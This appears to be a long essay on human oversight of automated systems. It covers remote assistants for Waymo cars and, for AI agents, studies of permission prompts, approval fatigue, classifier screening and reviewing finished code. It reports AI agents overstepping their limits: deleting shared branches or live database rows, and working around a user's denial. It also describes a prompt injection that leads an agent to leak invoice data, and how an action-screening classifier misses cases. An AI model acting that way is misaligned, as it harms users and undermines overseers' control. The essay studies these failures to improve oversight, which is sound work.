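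According to the NTSB's preliminary report, the Waymo car stopped, as it should have, and sent the remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car then passed the bus. The assistant, who was in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and a car behind it did the same. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody crashed.

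The software had correctly stopped the car, and the assistant's answer undid this. Other cars driving past the bus may have misled the assistant into thinking that it wasn't stopping traffic. The assistant may also have misread a small picture or answered before looking properly. An NTSB preliminary report leaves the cause to the final report, and CBS News reported in *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* that the investigation would probably take 12 to 14 months from January 2026.

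Remote assistants also handle situations that are less routine. In Santa Monica, California, a Waymo car braked but hit a pupil who had run into the road, causing minor injuries. According to the NTSB, an assistant in Novi called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. Dealing with a collision requires an assistant to understand what is happening across the whole street, which takes more than the glance and one-word reply needed to answer a question.

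The fan-out formula is a poor guide to how many cars such a person should serve. Suppose each car sends one question every two hours and an answer takes 30 seconds. The formula gives 7,200 / 30 + 1 = 241 cars per assistant. But questions about school buses arrive together, in the hour before school. The formula also doesn't account for wrong answers, so a person who answers quickly but badly gets a higher figure.

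Outsiders can't judge whether haste played a part in Austin without knowing how many cars each assistant serves, how quickly assistants are expected to answer and how the company trains them. School Bus Fleet reports that a US Senate investigation has raised new concerns about the companies' use of remote assistants.

The wrong answer was one incident among many. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US, had already sent Waymo a message in which Topka, the director of its Office of Defects Investigation, cited 19 documented cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses in Austin. Waymo changed its software in November 2025, but the cases continued. Chen (2026) reports in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* that NHTSA began to examine in November 2026 whether the change had worked.

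Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post summarising the agency's filing, reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the update. It also reports Waymo's statement that it has received no citations since March. An incident total like this can't separate cars that drove past a bus by themselves from cars that did so on an assistant's answer. The two cases would need different remedies, because better software can't correct a wrong answer that the car follows.

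### Questions with fixed answers

A yes-or-no question saves the assistant most of the planning and nearly all of the effort of expressing an instruction, two of the four parts of the work that Olsen and Goodrich distinguish. The assistant still needs to take in the scene, but this step becomes easier to skip because they can answer the question without understanding anything else about the street.

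The wording in Austin also combined two questions. "No" could mean that the vehicle wasn't a school bus, or that it was one but its signals were off. An assistant who couldn't see the signals might also have chosen "No". Separate questions and a "can't tell" button would make the answer clearer, and the assistant would have to look at the signals to answer the second question.

Designers must also decide how much weight to give an assistant's answer. Suppose the car's software estimates an 80% probability that the bus's signals are on, and assistants answer such questions correctly 95% of the time. If the assistant answers "No", either the signals are on and the assistant is wrong (0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04), or they are off and the assistant is right (0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19). The probability that the signals are on is therefore still 0.04 / 0.23, or about 17%. That is far too high for driving past a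 bus while children are getting on, and a stopped car loses little by waiting or asking a second assistant. The calculation assumes that the software and the assistant make mistakes independently. If a low sun blinds the camera that both rely on, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Which robot comes next

When several robots need attention, someone or something has to choose between them. Olsen and Goodrich compare three ways.

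| Who chooses | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The system shows each robot in turn | The operator spends no effort on choosing | An urgent case has to wait its turn |
| The operator picks from an overview | The choice can be better | Choosing takes longer as the fleet grows |
| The system shows the robot with the greatest estimated need | Almost no effort, and urgent cases can come first | A poor estimate can be worse than taking turns |

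The third way works like a security desk that displays whichever camera has detected the most movement. In a storm, the guard would see waving trees all night. Similarly, a robot with a broken wheel could stay at the top of a list ranked by lack of progress, although the best decision might be to abandon it. Olsen and Goodrich add that automatic selection may lengthen the time an operator needs to understand the situation, because the operator doesn't know why the system chose that robot. A short reason with the alert, such as "no progress for 60 seconds", is a form of transparency that the operator can read at a glance.

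A system that relies only on alerts misses any robot that has gone wrong without detecting it. Olsen and Goodrich found that users often noticed a robot wandering into a dead end before the robot detected a problem. Similarly, a robotaxi that fails to recognise a stopped school bus won't alert anyone. Operators can't realistically watch every robot all the time, because attention fades when little happens. In the *Attune* study, operators rarely looked at idle robots.

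Operators could instead spend part of their time randomly checking robots that have sent no alert. In the earlier example, an operator who spends a fifth of their time on these checks could handle four robots instead of five. The checks would find some of the errors that trigger no alert and give the operator a more accurate idea of how long the robots can work alone.

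## Approving an AI agent's actions

In Austin, a remote assistant gave a one-word answer to a question about a street that the car had been monitoring and the assistant had not. People who use AI agents often face similar questions. At each permission prompt, they approve or reject one step in a task whose other steps they may not have seen.

### A request to send a file

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. The agent reads a vendor's note containing planted instructions that lead it to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

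A conventional prompt shows a short description of this action, with buttons to allow or deny it. Nothing looks wrong, because the user asked the agent to send this auditor a file and report.csv is a natural name for a table of totals.

To see the problem, the user has to remember that they allowed the agent to share only totals and know that it built this file from the raw rows. The restriction is in an instruction they typed some time ago, and the file's origin is several steps back in the log. In Endsley's terms, the user can perceive the request but can't understand what it means or foresee that the auditor will receive the rows they wanted to withhold.

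In other cases the log doesn't help. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post by Anthropic, the US company that makes the coding agent Claude Code, describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are separate lines of work on the same program. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked some by matching their names to a pattern, and tried to delete them, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. To decide whether to approve the deletion, the user has to notice that the command acts on the server, and know who else needs those branches and whether anyone could restore them.

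### What more information does for the user

Hossain and colleagues tested how much a better prompt helps. Each of 80 unpaid volunteers used one of four prompts to judge 12 requests, six of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
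| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Also the original instruction and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice case, the statement in the last version said that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would pass it to the auditor. The user had to decide whether that was allowed. The statement included links to the steps in the log that supported it.

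Most of the improvement came with the added facts. Putting the combined effect into one statement may have helped further, but the evidence is weak. After adjustment, people approved 7.9 percentage points fewer forbidden requests with the statement than with the log, with a plausible range from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more. When the violation depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 forbidden requests with both the statement and the log.

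Better prompts also take longer to answer. Someone who answers 60 prompts a day would spend about 16 minutes on the shortest version and 33 on the last one. The volunteers rated the workload of the last version at 43 out of 100, against 27 for the shortest. They had good reason to make the effort, because reviewing was their whole task and half of the requests were bad, whereas hardly any are in everyday use.

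### Why people stop reading

Habituation is a weakening response to a signal that is repeated without consequence. It differs from the automaticity of a practised skill, but a user who answers many prompts probably develops both, reading less of each prompt and pressing "allow" sooner.

Suppose a programmer has approved thirty requests from an AI agent in one morning, to run tests, list files and install a package. They read the first few closely, but reading never changed their answer. By the thirtieth, they recognise the approval box without taking in the command. A request to delete a shared database would appear in the same box with the same buttons, so they could approve it without noticing.

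Designers of security warnings faced this problem long before AI agents. According to Hossain and colleagues, a 2012 study found that few people paid attention to or understood the permission screens shown when they install an app. Böhme and Köpsell found in 2010 that people accept consent dialogs without weighing them when the dialogs resemble familiar boilerplate. Akhawe and Felt found in 2013 that how well a warning works depends strongly on its design, so habituation is not the only influence. The problem is harder with agents because a coding agent composes new commands as it works, whereas an app asks for a few kinds of access, such as to contacts or location.

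Reading less can also be a sensible choice. If one request in a thousand is harmful and each takes 16 seconds to read, the user reads for more than four hours to catch one harmful request. That is worthwhile if the request would wipe a customer database, but not if it would overwrite a scratch file. However, the user can't know in advance how much harm a skipped request would do.

### What an approval rate can't show

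According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. The company takes this as a sign that many users approve without reading. In an earlier engineering post, it reported 93%.

An approval rate alone doesn't show how carefully a reviewer checks requests. Suppose 30 of 1,000 requests are harmful. A perfect reviewer refuses those 30 and approves 97%. A reviewer who refuses 30 requests at random without reading them also approves 97%, but stops only about one harmful request on average. If only one request in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9%, and a reviewer who approves 97% is refusing at least 29 harmless requests.

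Anthropic also reports that when the agent presents a plan for the whole task, users reject it 39% of the time, so the same people do sometimes say no. But a plan contains more to disagree with, since users may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach, whereas they seldom have a reason to refuse a request to run the tests. To find out whether people read prompts, a researcher has to know which requests are harmful, and the simplest way is to plant a harmful one.

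### One planted command

Anthropic tested whether 1,053 paid professional testers would approve a clearly dangerous command. It hired them through a research vendor, and they knew the work only as a coding study. Partway through each session, which took place in an environment made for the study, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed.

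Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) stopped the command. Anthropic's classifier, a program that checks each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%), including 800 that testers had approved. The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed, so adding their review to the classifier would have raised the share of commands blocked to 89.6%.

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The drop is consistent with habituation, but people who click quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, and they may have been careless from the start. It is harder to explain why testers missed about 83% of the commands even early on. They may have brought the habit from earlier work, failed to recognise the danger, or not cared about a project that wasn't theirs.

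The 13.6% figure may not apply to all users. Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify making the classifier the default. People working on their own code might catch more, because they have more to lose and know which commands are normal there, or less, because they have clicked through far more prompts. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the study can't distinguish testers who never read the prompts from those who missed one by bad luck. Still, none of these problems would easily explain the whole gap between 14% and 89%.

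Anthropic also had a language model grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. In 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval, the agent took a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of the sessions with the classifier. Users chose the mode themselves, and some may keep manual approval on because their work is riskier, which would make manual approval look worse than it is.

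### What experienced users do instead

By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets commands run without approval. Most of these rules allowed any command, or any program in a language such as Python, which is almost as broad because a program can do nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all approval prompts turned off.

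In Anthropic's usage study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, stopping it in around 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of the agent's work), compared with 5% for new users.

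Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent but have changed how they do it, letting it work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, and it is the best available evidence that people can approve actions automatically and still pay attention.

But some of the rise would happen even if people did not become more attentive. People who approve each step can object by clicking "deny", but once they switch off the prompts, they have to interrupt instead. For example, someone who sees three prompts per turn and denies 3% of them objects in about 9% of turns without interrupting. People who find the agent frustrating may also leave before their 750th session.

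The reasons for interrupting are mixed too. Claude itself sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections, and so probably understood what the agent was doing. Another 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, which a user can often tell without understanding the work. The interruption rate nearly doubled, but experienced users still let more than nine turns in ten run to the end, and The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reported that they "don't intervene much more often".

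### What practitioners say about it

Usage logs don't record what people think they are approving. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. They then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

In the survey, 73.0% said they fully understood what their agents did. Almost half of the interviewees, who had to explain themselves at length, described their understanding as partial or absent. They were mostly confident about what they could see, such as changed files and output. They were less sure how the agent chose its steps, how it determined when to ask for input, and what happened to their data. In the survey, 62.6% had also doubted whether an agent was doing what it claimed.

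Just under half (47.7%) said they read permission requests carefully. A third skimmed them, about as many looked mainly at the file named in the request, and a fifth approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Another said that clicking every ten seconds defeats the point of a faster tool.

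About three quarters of people told the researchers that they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they look harder at anything unexpected. Rationing attention this way is sensible, but it depends on noticing that a request is unusual, and the request to send report.csv would not stand out.

Some said there were things they would never allow, including access to sensitive data (61.7%) and administrator rights (56.1%). Salerno and colleagues relied on what people reported and did not observe them, and they recruited partly through online communities, where people with strong opinions may be more likely to answer. A user can also sincerely hold such a limit and break it without noticing. For example, if they have a rule that allows any Python program, the agent can use one to read or delete files without asking.

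Refusing a request may also achieve less than the user thinks. One interviewee denied an agent several requests while it was debugging. The agent stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the limits they had meant to set. Looking for another way after a refusal is often useful, but a single "deny" button doesn't distinguish between rejecting one command and forbidding the agent to read the user's passwords by any route. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users rule out a whole approach as well as one action.

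### Whether oversight wears out the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that approving an agent's work gradually makes people worse at judging it. Agents produce plans, reasoning and results faster than anyone can review them, and interrupt for approval so often that people pay less attention. People's own skills also fade, as with Bainbridge's plant operators.

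Approving an AI agent's actions adds a danger that the plants did not have, because developers may treat approvals as a sign that the agent did well and train later versions on them. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, the training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which make it even easier to approve without thinking.

The best supported of these claims is that attention drops, and the evidence includes the testers' results after 50 prompts. The evidence that skills fade comes largely from other uses of automation and AI, such as essay writing. Mitchell and colleagues suggest the training loop as a possibility but did not measure it.

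They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise while the plan is still unfolding. Anthropic's interruption figures suggest that people do adapt to some extent, but don't show whether people interrupt when it matters.

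Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies including regular work without AI, rotation between tasks, and reviewing related actions in one batch. People could also write down their own view before seeing the agent's. An employer could plant known errors in an agent's output, much as Anthropic did with its testers, and give anyone who misses them a break or more training. Planted errors would also make reading worthwhile more often, because reviewers would sometimes find one. But they add to the number of prompts, and Mitchell and colleagues concede that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance. They have not tested whether the remedies work for people who oversee agents.

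### Approving a plan

In other designs, the user answers fewer questions or different ones. The simplest is to show the user a plan before the agent starts, so they can judge the task as a whole, in terms close to their own request. This suits how people already divide the work with agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, people typically made most decisions about what to do, and the agent made most decisions about how to do it.

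The 39% rejection rate shows that users engage with plans, but not that their objections prevent harm. A user who has approved a plan understands what the agent intends to do and roughly why, but doesn't know whether the agent keeps to the plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do. In the invoice case, the plan would have been to reconcile the invoices, add them up and send the totals, and the user would have been right to approve it. The agent departed from the plan only after reading the vendor's note.

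### Stopping at checkpoints

An agent can also pause partway and ask whether its work so far is correct. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, calculated when such pauses save time by weighing the time each check takes against the time it takes to find an error and redo everything after it.

In one task, an agent added items to a shopping cart in 8 steps of 20 seconds each, with an 87.5% chance of getting each step right. The chance of a run without errors was 0.875^8, or about 34%. If step 2 goes wrong and the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo steps 2 to 8, which takes 140 seconds. If the user also checks after step 4, the agent redoes only steps 2 to 4, which takes 60 seconds. If step 8 goes wrong instead, the early check saves no time and makes the run longer.

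Forty-eight people then supervised a simulated agent in three kinds of task, checking its work either at the calculated points or only at the end. Checking at the calculated points cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds (13.5%), and 81% of participants preferred it. As in the example, the benefit depended on where the error was. The intermediate checks saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late.

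Each check also took 38% less time, since users had to review only the latest steps. Users with checkpoints probably understand each stretch of work better than those who have to search the whole history, but Zhou and colleagues measured time and preference, not what people knew. They also didn't compare checkpoints with approval of every step. Six of each person's seven trials contained an error, so participants had strong reason to look for errors.

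The calculation assumes that the agent can redo whatever went wrong, but it can't undo some actions, such as sending an email to an auditor. Zhou and colleagues therefore suggest mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems.

### Rules written in advance

Users can also decide once whether to allow a whole category of actions. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond them.

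One group of users approved every action. In a second group, a language model let 8 actions through and passed 10 to the user, including all 7 that went too far. Users in the last group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private data.

| | Approve every action | Model screens first | User's own rules |
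|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Excessive actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Excessive actions approved when the user was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The people who wrote their own rules got the weakest protection. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which put off most decisions, and then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. They had manually approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead.

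It is unclear why people with rules approved more. People who set "never" dropped out of the later prompts, leaving a somewhat more permissive group to answer them. But "never" was rare outside private data, and approval was higher for all seven actions. Having rules may have made people feel protected, though the experiment didn't test this. Yan also assigned some late recruits directly to the group with rules, so assignment was not fully random. The difference from the screened group was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

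An action labelled excessive can still be welcome. Most people in every group let the agent phone the airport to confirm the flight, though nobody had asked it to. Some of the approvals were therefore probably deliberate decisions to accept something helpful.

People who approved each action blocked 60% of the excessive ones, while Anthropic's testers stopped only 14% of the planted commands. The first group's actions were easier to understand, 7 of the 18 were excessive, and 18 prompts gave people little time to start approving out of habit. A short experiment with many bad requests therefore probably makes manual approval look more effective than it is. The rules help users understand their own limits, since users have to think about what an agent may spend or delete. But the rules don't settle a particular case unless the answer is "allow" or "never".

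### Learning from earlier answers

Software can also try to learn the rules from what the user does. Salerno and colleagues describe Hedwig, a system by Shukla and colleagues that learns guidelines from a developer's decisions and feedback, and uses them to adjust when a coding agent asks for further input. Unlike fixed rules, this approach can adapt when people want different amounts of control in different tasks or change their minds over time.

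Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline instead of a preference. A system that treated every click by Anthropic's testers as a considered choice would have learned that most of them accept dangerous commands. Corrections and refusals are better evidence of what people want because they take effort.

The user may also lose track of what the system has learned. If a prompt stops appearing, the agent may have stopped taking that action, or it may now take it without asking. An editable list of the learned guidelines, in plain words, would at least let the user check.

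### Leaving the checks to software

Claude Code's classifier replaces the person at most approval prompts. The agent may read files and edit them inside the project without any check, since users can review and undo those edits. Riskier actions, such as most commands, go to the classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action.

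The classifier works in two passes: a quick one flags anything doubtful, and a slower one rechecks the flagged actions. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, the second pass cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, it raised the share of misses from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly counted something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to "clean up" some code changes doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the shared history.

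When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand again. Anthropic made this mode the default for most individual and team subscribers in August 2026 and announced in October that it would extend the mode to most Claude apps. Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

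Of all these designs, screening leaves the user knowing least about the work in progress, because they see only their request, the occasional block and the result. Even a correct warning may not be enough, since Yan's participants approved nearly half of the excessive actions that the model had rightly passed to them. A user who gets a request after letting an agent run for an hour is like the operator called to a stopped delivery robot, and a prompt that shows only the blocked command doesn't tell them what has happened.

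## Understanding work an AI agent has finished

When an agent finishes a task, the user has to decide whether to accept the result. Suppose an agent has fixed invoices that showed the wrong date for Australian customers. It could have converted each date when the program prints an invoice, or changed how the program stores dates. New invoices look right either way, but the second method may also change the dates on last year's invoices. The user did not see the agent choose, and the summary may not mention that there was a choice.

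An agent's finished work gives few clues to whether it is correct. A person who struggled with a task often leaves gaps or an apologetic note, but an agent's faulty code can look as complete as its correct code. The code may also pass every test and still be wrong, because tests cover only the cases somebody thought of, which may not include old invoices, for example. A silent defect is an error in finished work that the available checks do not reveal.

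Most practitioners say they check more than test results. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 73.9% said they review an agent's changes by hand, and 67.0% said they check its reasoning trace or logs. People can check less under time pressure. One of the interviewees, describing a job due in three hours, said they would read nothing, test the result and ship it if it worked.

Some users check an agent's work only when something breaks. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026). One looked at little of an agent's work "unless it is not working". Another started checking properly again only after an AI cited an article that did not exist. Such users have no reason to look for a defect that causes no obvious problem.

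### A defect that passes the checks

Dissanayake and colleagues then planted silent defects to see who would find them. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python programming skills each did six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent wrote correct code. In two others it wrote faulty code that failed the automatic checks, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two it wrote faulty code that passed the checks.

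Participants had to pass the checks before handing in their work. The researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functionality and that passing them did not guarantee the code met every requirement. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and ask the agent questions.

One task was to calculate what each member owes from a list of charges. Approved charges add to the total, refunds reduce it, and cancelled charges don't count. The planted defect made the code ignore refunds, as if they were cancelled charges. A member with an approved charge of $50 and a refund of $50 should owe nothing, but the code would output $50.

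Participants who reran the task's example or asked the agent to check its own code might still miss the defect. Even a careful-looking test with a cancelled charge would pass, because the code handled cancellations correctly. To find the defect, participants had to read the relevant lines closely or test a refund and know what the result should be.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 attempts with a usable result (39%). The table shows how far each attempt got.

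| What the participant did | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Relied on the compulsory checks alone | 6 |
| Looked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Tested a real risk, but not the one that had gone wrong | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect after a relevant test | 26 |
| Fixed the defect in another way | 2 |

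Almost everyone did some checking, but they had difficulty thinking of the right question to ask. Most people who missed a defect never ran a test that could have exposed it, while people who saw revealing evidence usually understood it.

Some defects were much harder to find than others. Participants fixed the refund defect in 9 of 12 attempts, but only 1 of 12 fixed a defect in a task about merging overlapping class times. That code also merged back-to-back classes, so a 9-to-10 class and a 10-to-11 class in the same room became one. The overall figure of 39% therefore depends on which defects the researchers chose.

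### Confidence, time and skill

Participants rarely seemed to suspect they had missed something. After each task, they rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their solution met every requirement. They chose 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 attempts where the defect remained. Average confidence was 4.08 in the class-time task, where almost everyone failed, and 4.50 in the refund task, where most succeeded.

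Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Sixteen people fixed one of their two silent defects and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. These ratings were useful only for comparing one person's checks with each other, since people who gave higher ratings overall did not generally check more. A team leader might therefore learn more by asking "did you check this more than usual?" than by asking "are you sure?" However, participants gave the ratings after the task, and finding a defect can make someone feel thorough.

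Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time went into repairing the code, so five more minutes of looking would not necessarily have revealed the defect. People who succeeded also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Keystroke counts would therefore probably be a poor way to judge reviewers. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish success from failure.

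Participants who were better at Python fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Frequent use may teach people how to get work out of an agent but not how to judge that work.

After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had done. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Participants did extra checks about as often as before but targeted them better, and their average confidence hardly changed. One participant said that the results had made them suspect "a trap" in the tasks. Practice may explain part of the improvement, because the study had no comparison group that didn't see the results.

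A visible failure may also make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came directly after a task with a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. One success may have been enough to restore their trust, but those 11 attempts came from only six people, who may have been worse at finding defects. Participants also did no better overall after a visible failure than before one. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

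As with the experiments on permission prompts, these results may not carry over to everyday work. A third of the tasks contained a silent defect, and one participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and did not seem to need much effort.

### Asking people about their own code

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) used a comprehension test rather than a planted defect. They tested 54 computer science students who had built a browser game, a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board in which each player places two symbols per turn.

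One group used an agent that edited the students' files directly. The other used a chatbot that gave only short, general snippets, so those students had to write or adapt the code themselves. Afterwards, both groups answered 12 questions about their own code without access to the files. They had to say which functions the code contained, what a particular piece was for, and how the website would change if that piece changed. The researchers had not told them to expect questions.

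The students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements than the chatbot users, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve, the average chatbot user understood their code better than at least 79% of the agent users. The agent users could review each edit before accepting it and read summaries of what the agent had done, but they still scored lower. Students who pasted in ready-made prompts or accepted edits automatically tended to understand less.

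With the agent, novices handed in code as accurate as that of more skilled students but understood it less well. A teacher or manager who saw only the working game could not have told the two groups apart.

The students then had to extend their game, for example by adding a reset button and a new way to win, with only the chatbot to help. The agent users did slightly better than the other students, probably because they started from better code. After the researchers adjusted for how accurate each student's first version was, the agent users did worse. This second comparison is less reliable, because students who built an accurate game without the agent were probably stronger programmers to begin with.

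Some of the questions matter less than others for judging an agent's work, because a reviewer can look up facts such as whether a function exists. Agent users did worse on three of the four kinds of question, but not on the one about how the website would change, which comes closest to anticipating what a program will do. This shows that they knew less about their code, but it is weaker evidence that they could not predict its behaviour. Both tools also used GPT-4.1, an older model, and the program was small. A newer agent could produce far more code for the same student to understand.

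People may also learn less from work that AI does for them. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which professional software engineers learned a new library of ready-made code with or without AI. According to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), of the 52 participants, those with AI scored 17% lower on a later test without it. They did not finish the work significantly faster either. In screen recordings, lower scores were linked to handing the work over to AI, while people who stayed engaged with the material learned more. But participants chose how to work, so those who stayed engaged may have been keener to learn in the first place.

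Another experiment found the opposite overall effect. Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave some of 211 people access to an AI assistant, and that group scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than the others on a later test without it. Most of the gain remained a week later. The gain went mainly to people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they lost access. Both experiments suggest that how people use AI matters more than whether they use it, although neither assigned people to use it in a particular way.

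Neither experiment measured whether people who learn or understand less also miss more defects. Skilled Python programmers got better results in *Looks Fine to Me*, which suggests such a link, but that finding concerns the general skill they already had, not their understanding of a particular program.

### More changes than people can read

In a company, colleagues of the person who delegated the work can also catch errors in it. Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which colleagues can inspect before anyone merges it into the shared program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies this process at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company set a goal of using AI to help double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to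 April 2026.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Pull requests that a colleague reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a colleague wrote a review comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

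The 564 developers who were active for at least three months submitted 2.09 times as many pull requests as before, but that figure includes the effects of company-wide changes. In the main estimate by He and colleagues, the gain associated with AI use is smaller, at 1.46 times.

Because more people were submitting changes, the number of pull requests at the company grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. For every 100 pull requests before, there were now 310. If the percentages in the table describe the same periods, colleagues reviewed 89 of the first 100 and about 211 of the 310. They reviewed more pull requests than before, but the number that no colleague reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

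The company's quality measures stayed fairly steady. He and colleagues call the merge rate essentially flat, although it fell by six percentage points. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. After merging a change labelled as AI-written, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the code. He and colleagues take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that their measures miss many defects.

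None of these figures shows that people understood the changes. A steady merge rate is weak evidence of understanding if reviewers have become more lenient. Developers revert a change only after someone notices a problem, so a silent defect is not counted until it does visible harm. Growing volume can also lower the share of reverts while their number rises. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, each developer's reverts rose to 1.4 times their earlier number and all pull requests to 1.8 times, so the share of reverts fell by about a fifth.

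The data are even less informative about how much of the code people read. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. A reviewer who approves without comment may have read every line and found nothing wrong, or may not have opened the file. The data also don't show how much the developers who submitted the changes had read, although the company had labelled about 90% of the pull requests as AI-written by the end.

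*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects, reports that reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines over time on every kind of pull request. The comment rate on changes without detectable AI use fell to about the same level as the rate on AI-assisted ones. In a typical quarter, colleagues were 8.1 percentage points less likely to review an AI-assisted change. This review gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few very prolific people may account for it.

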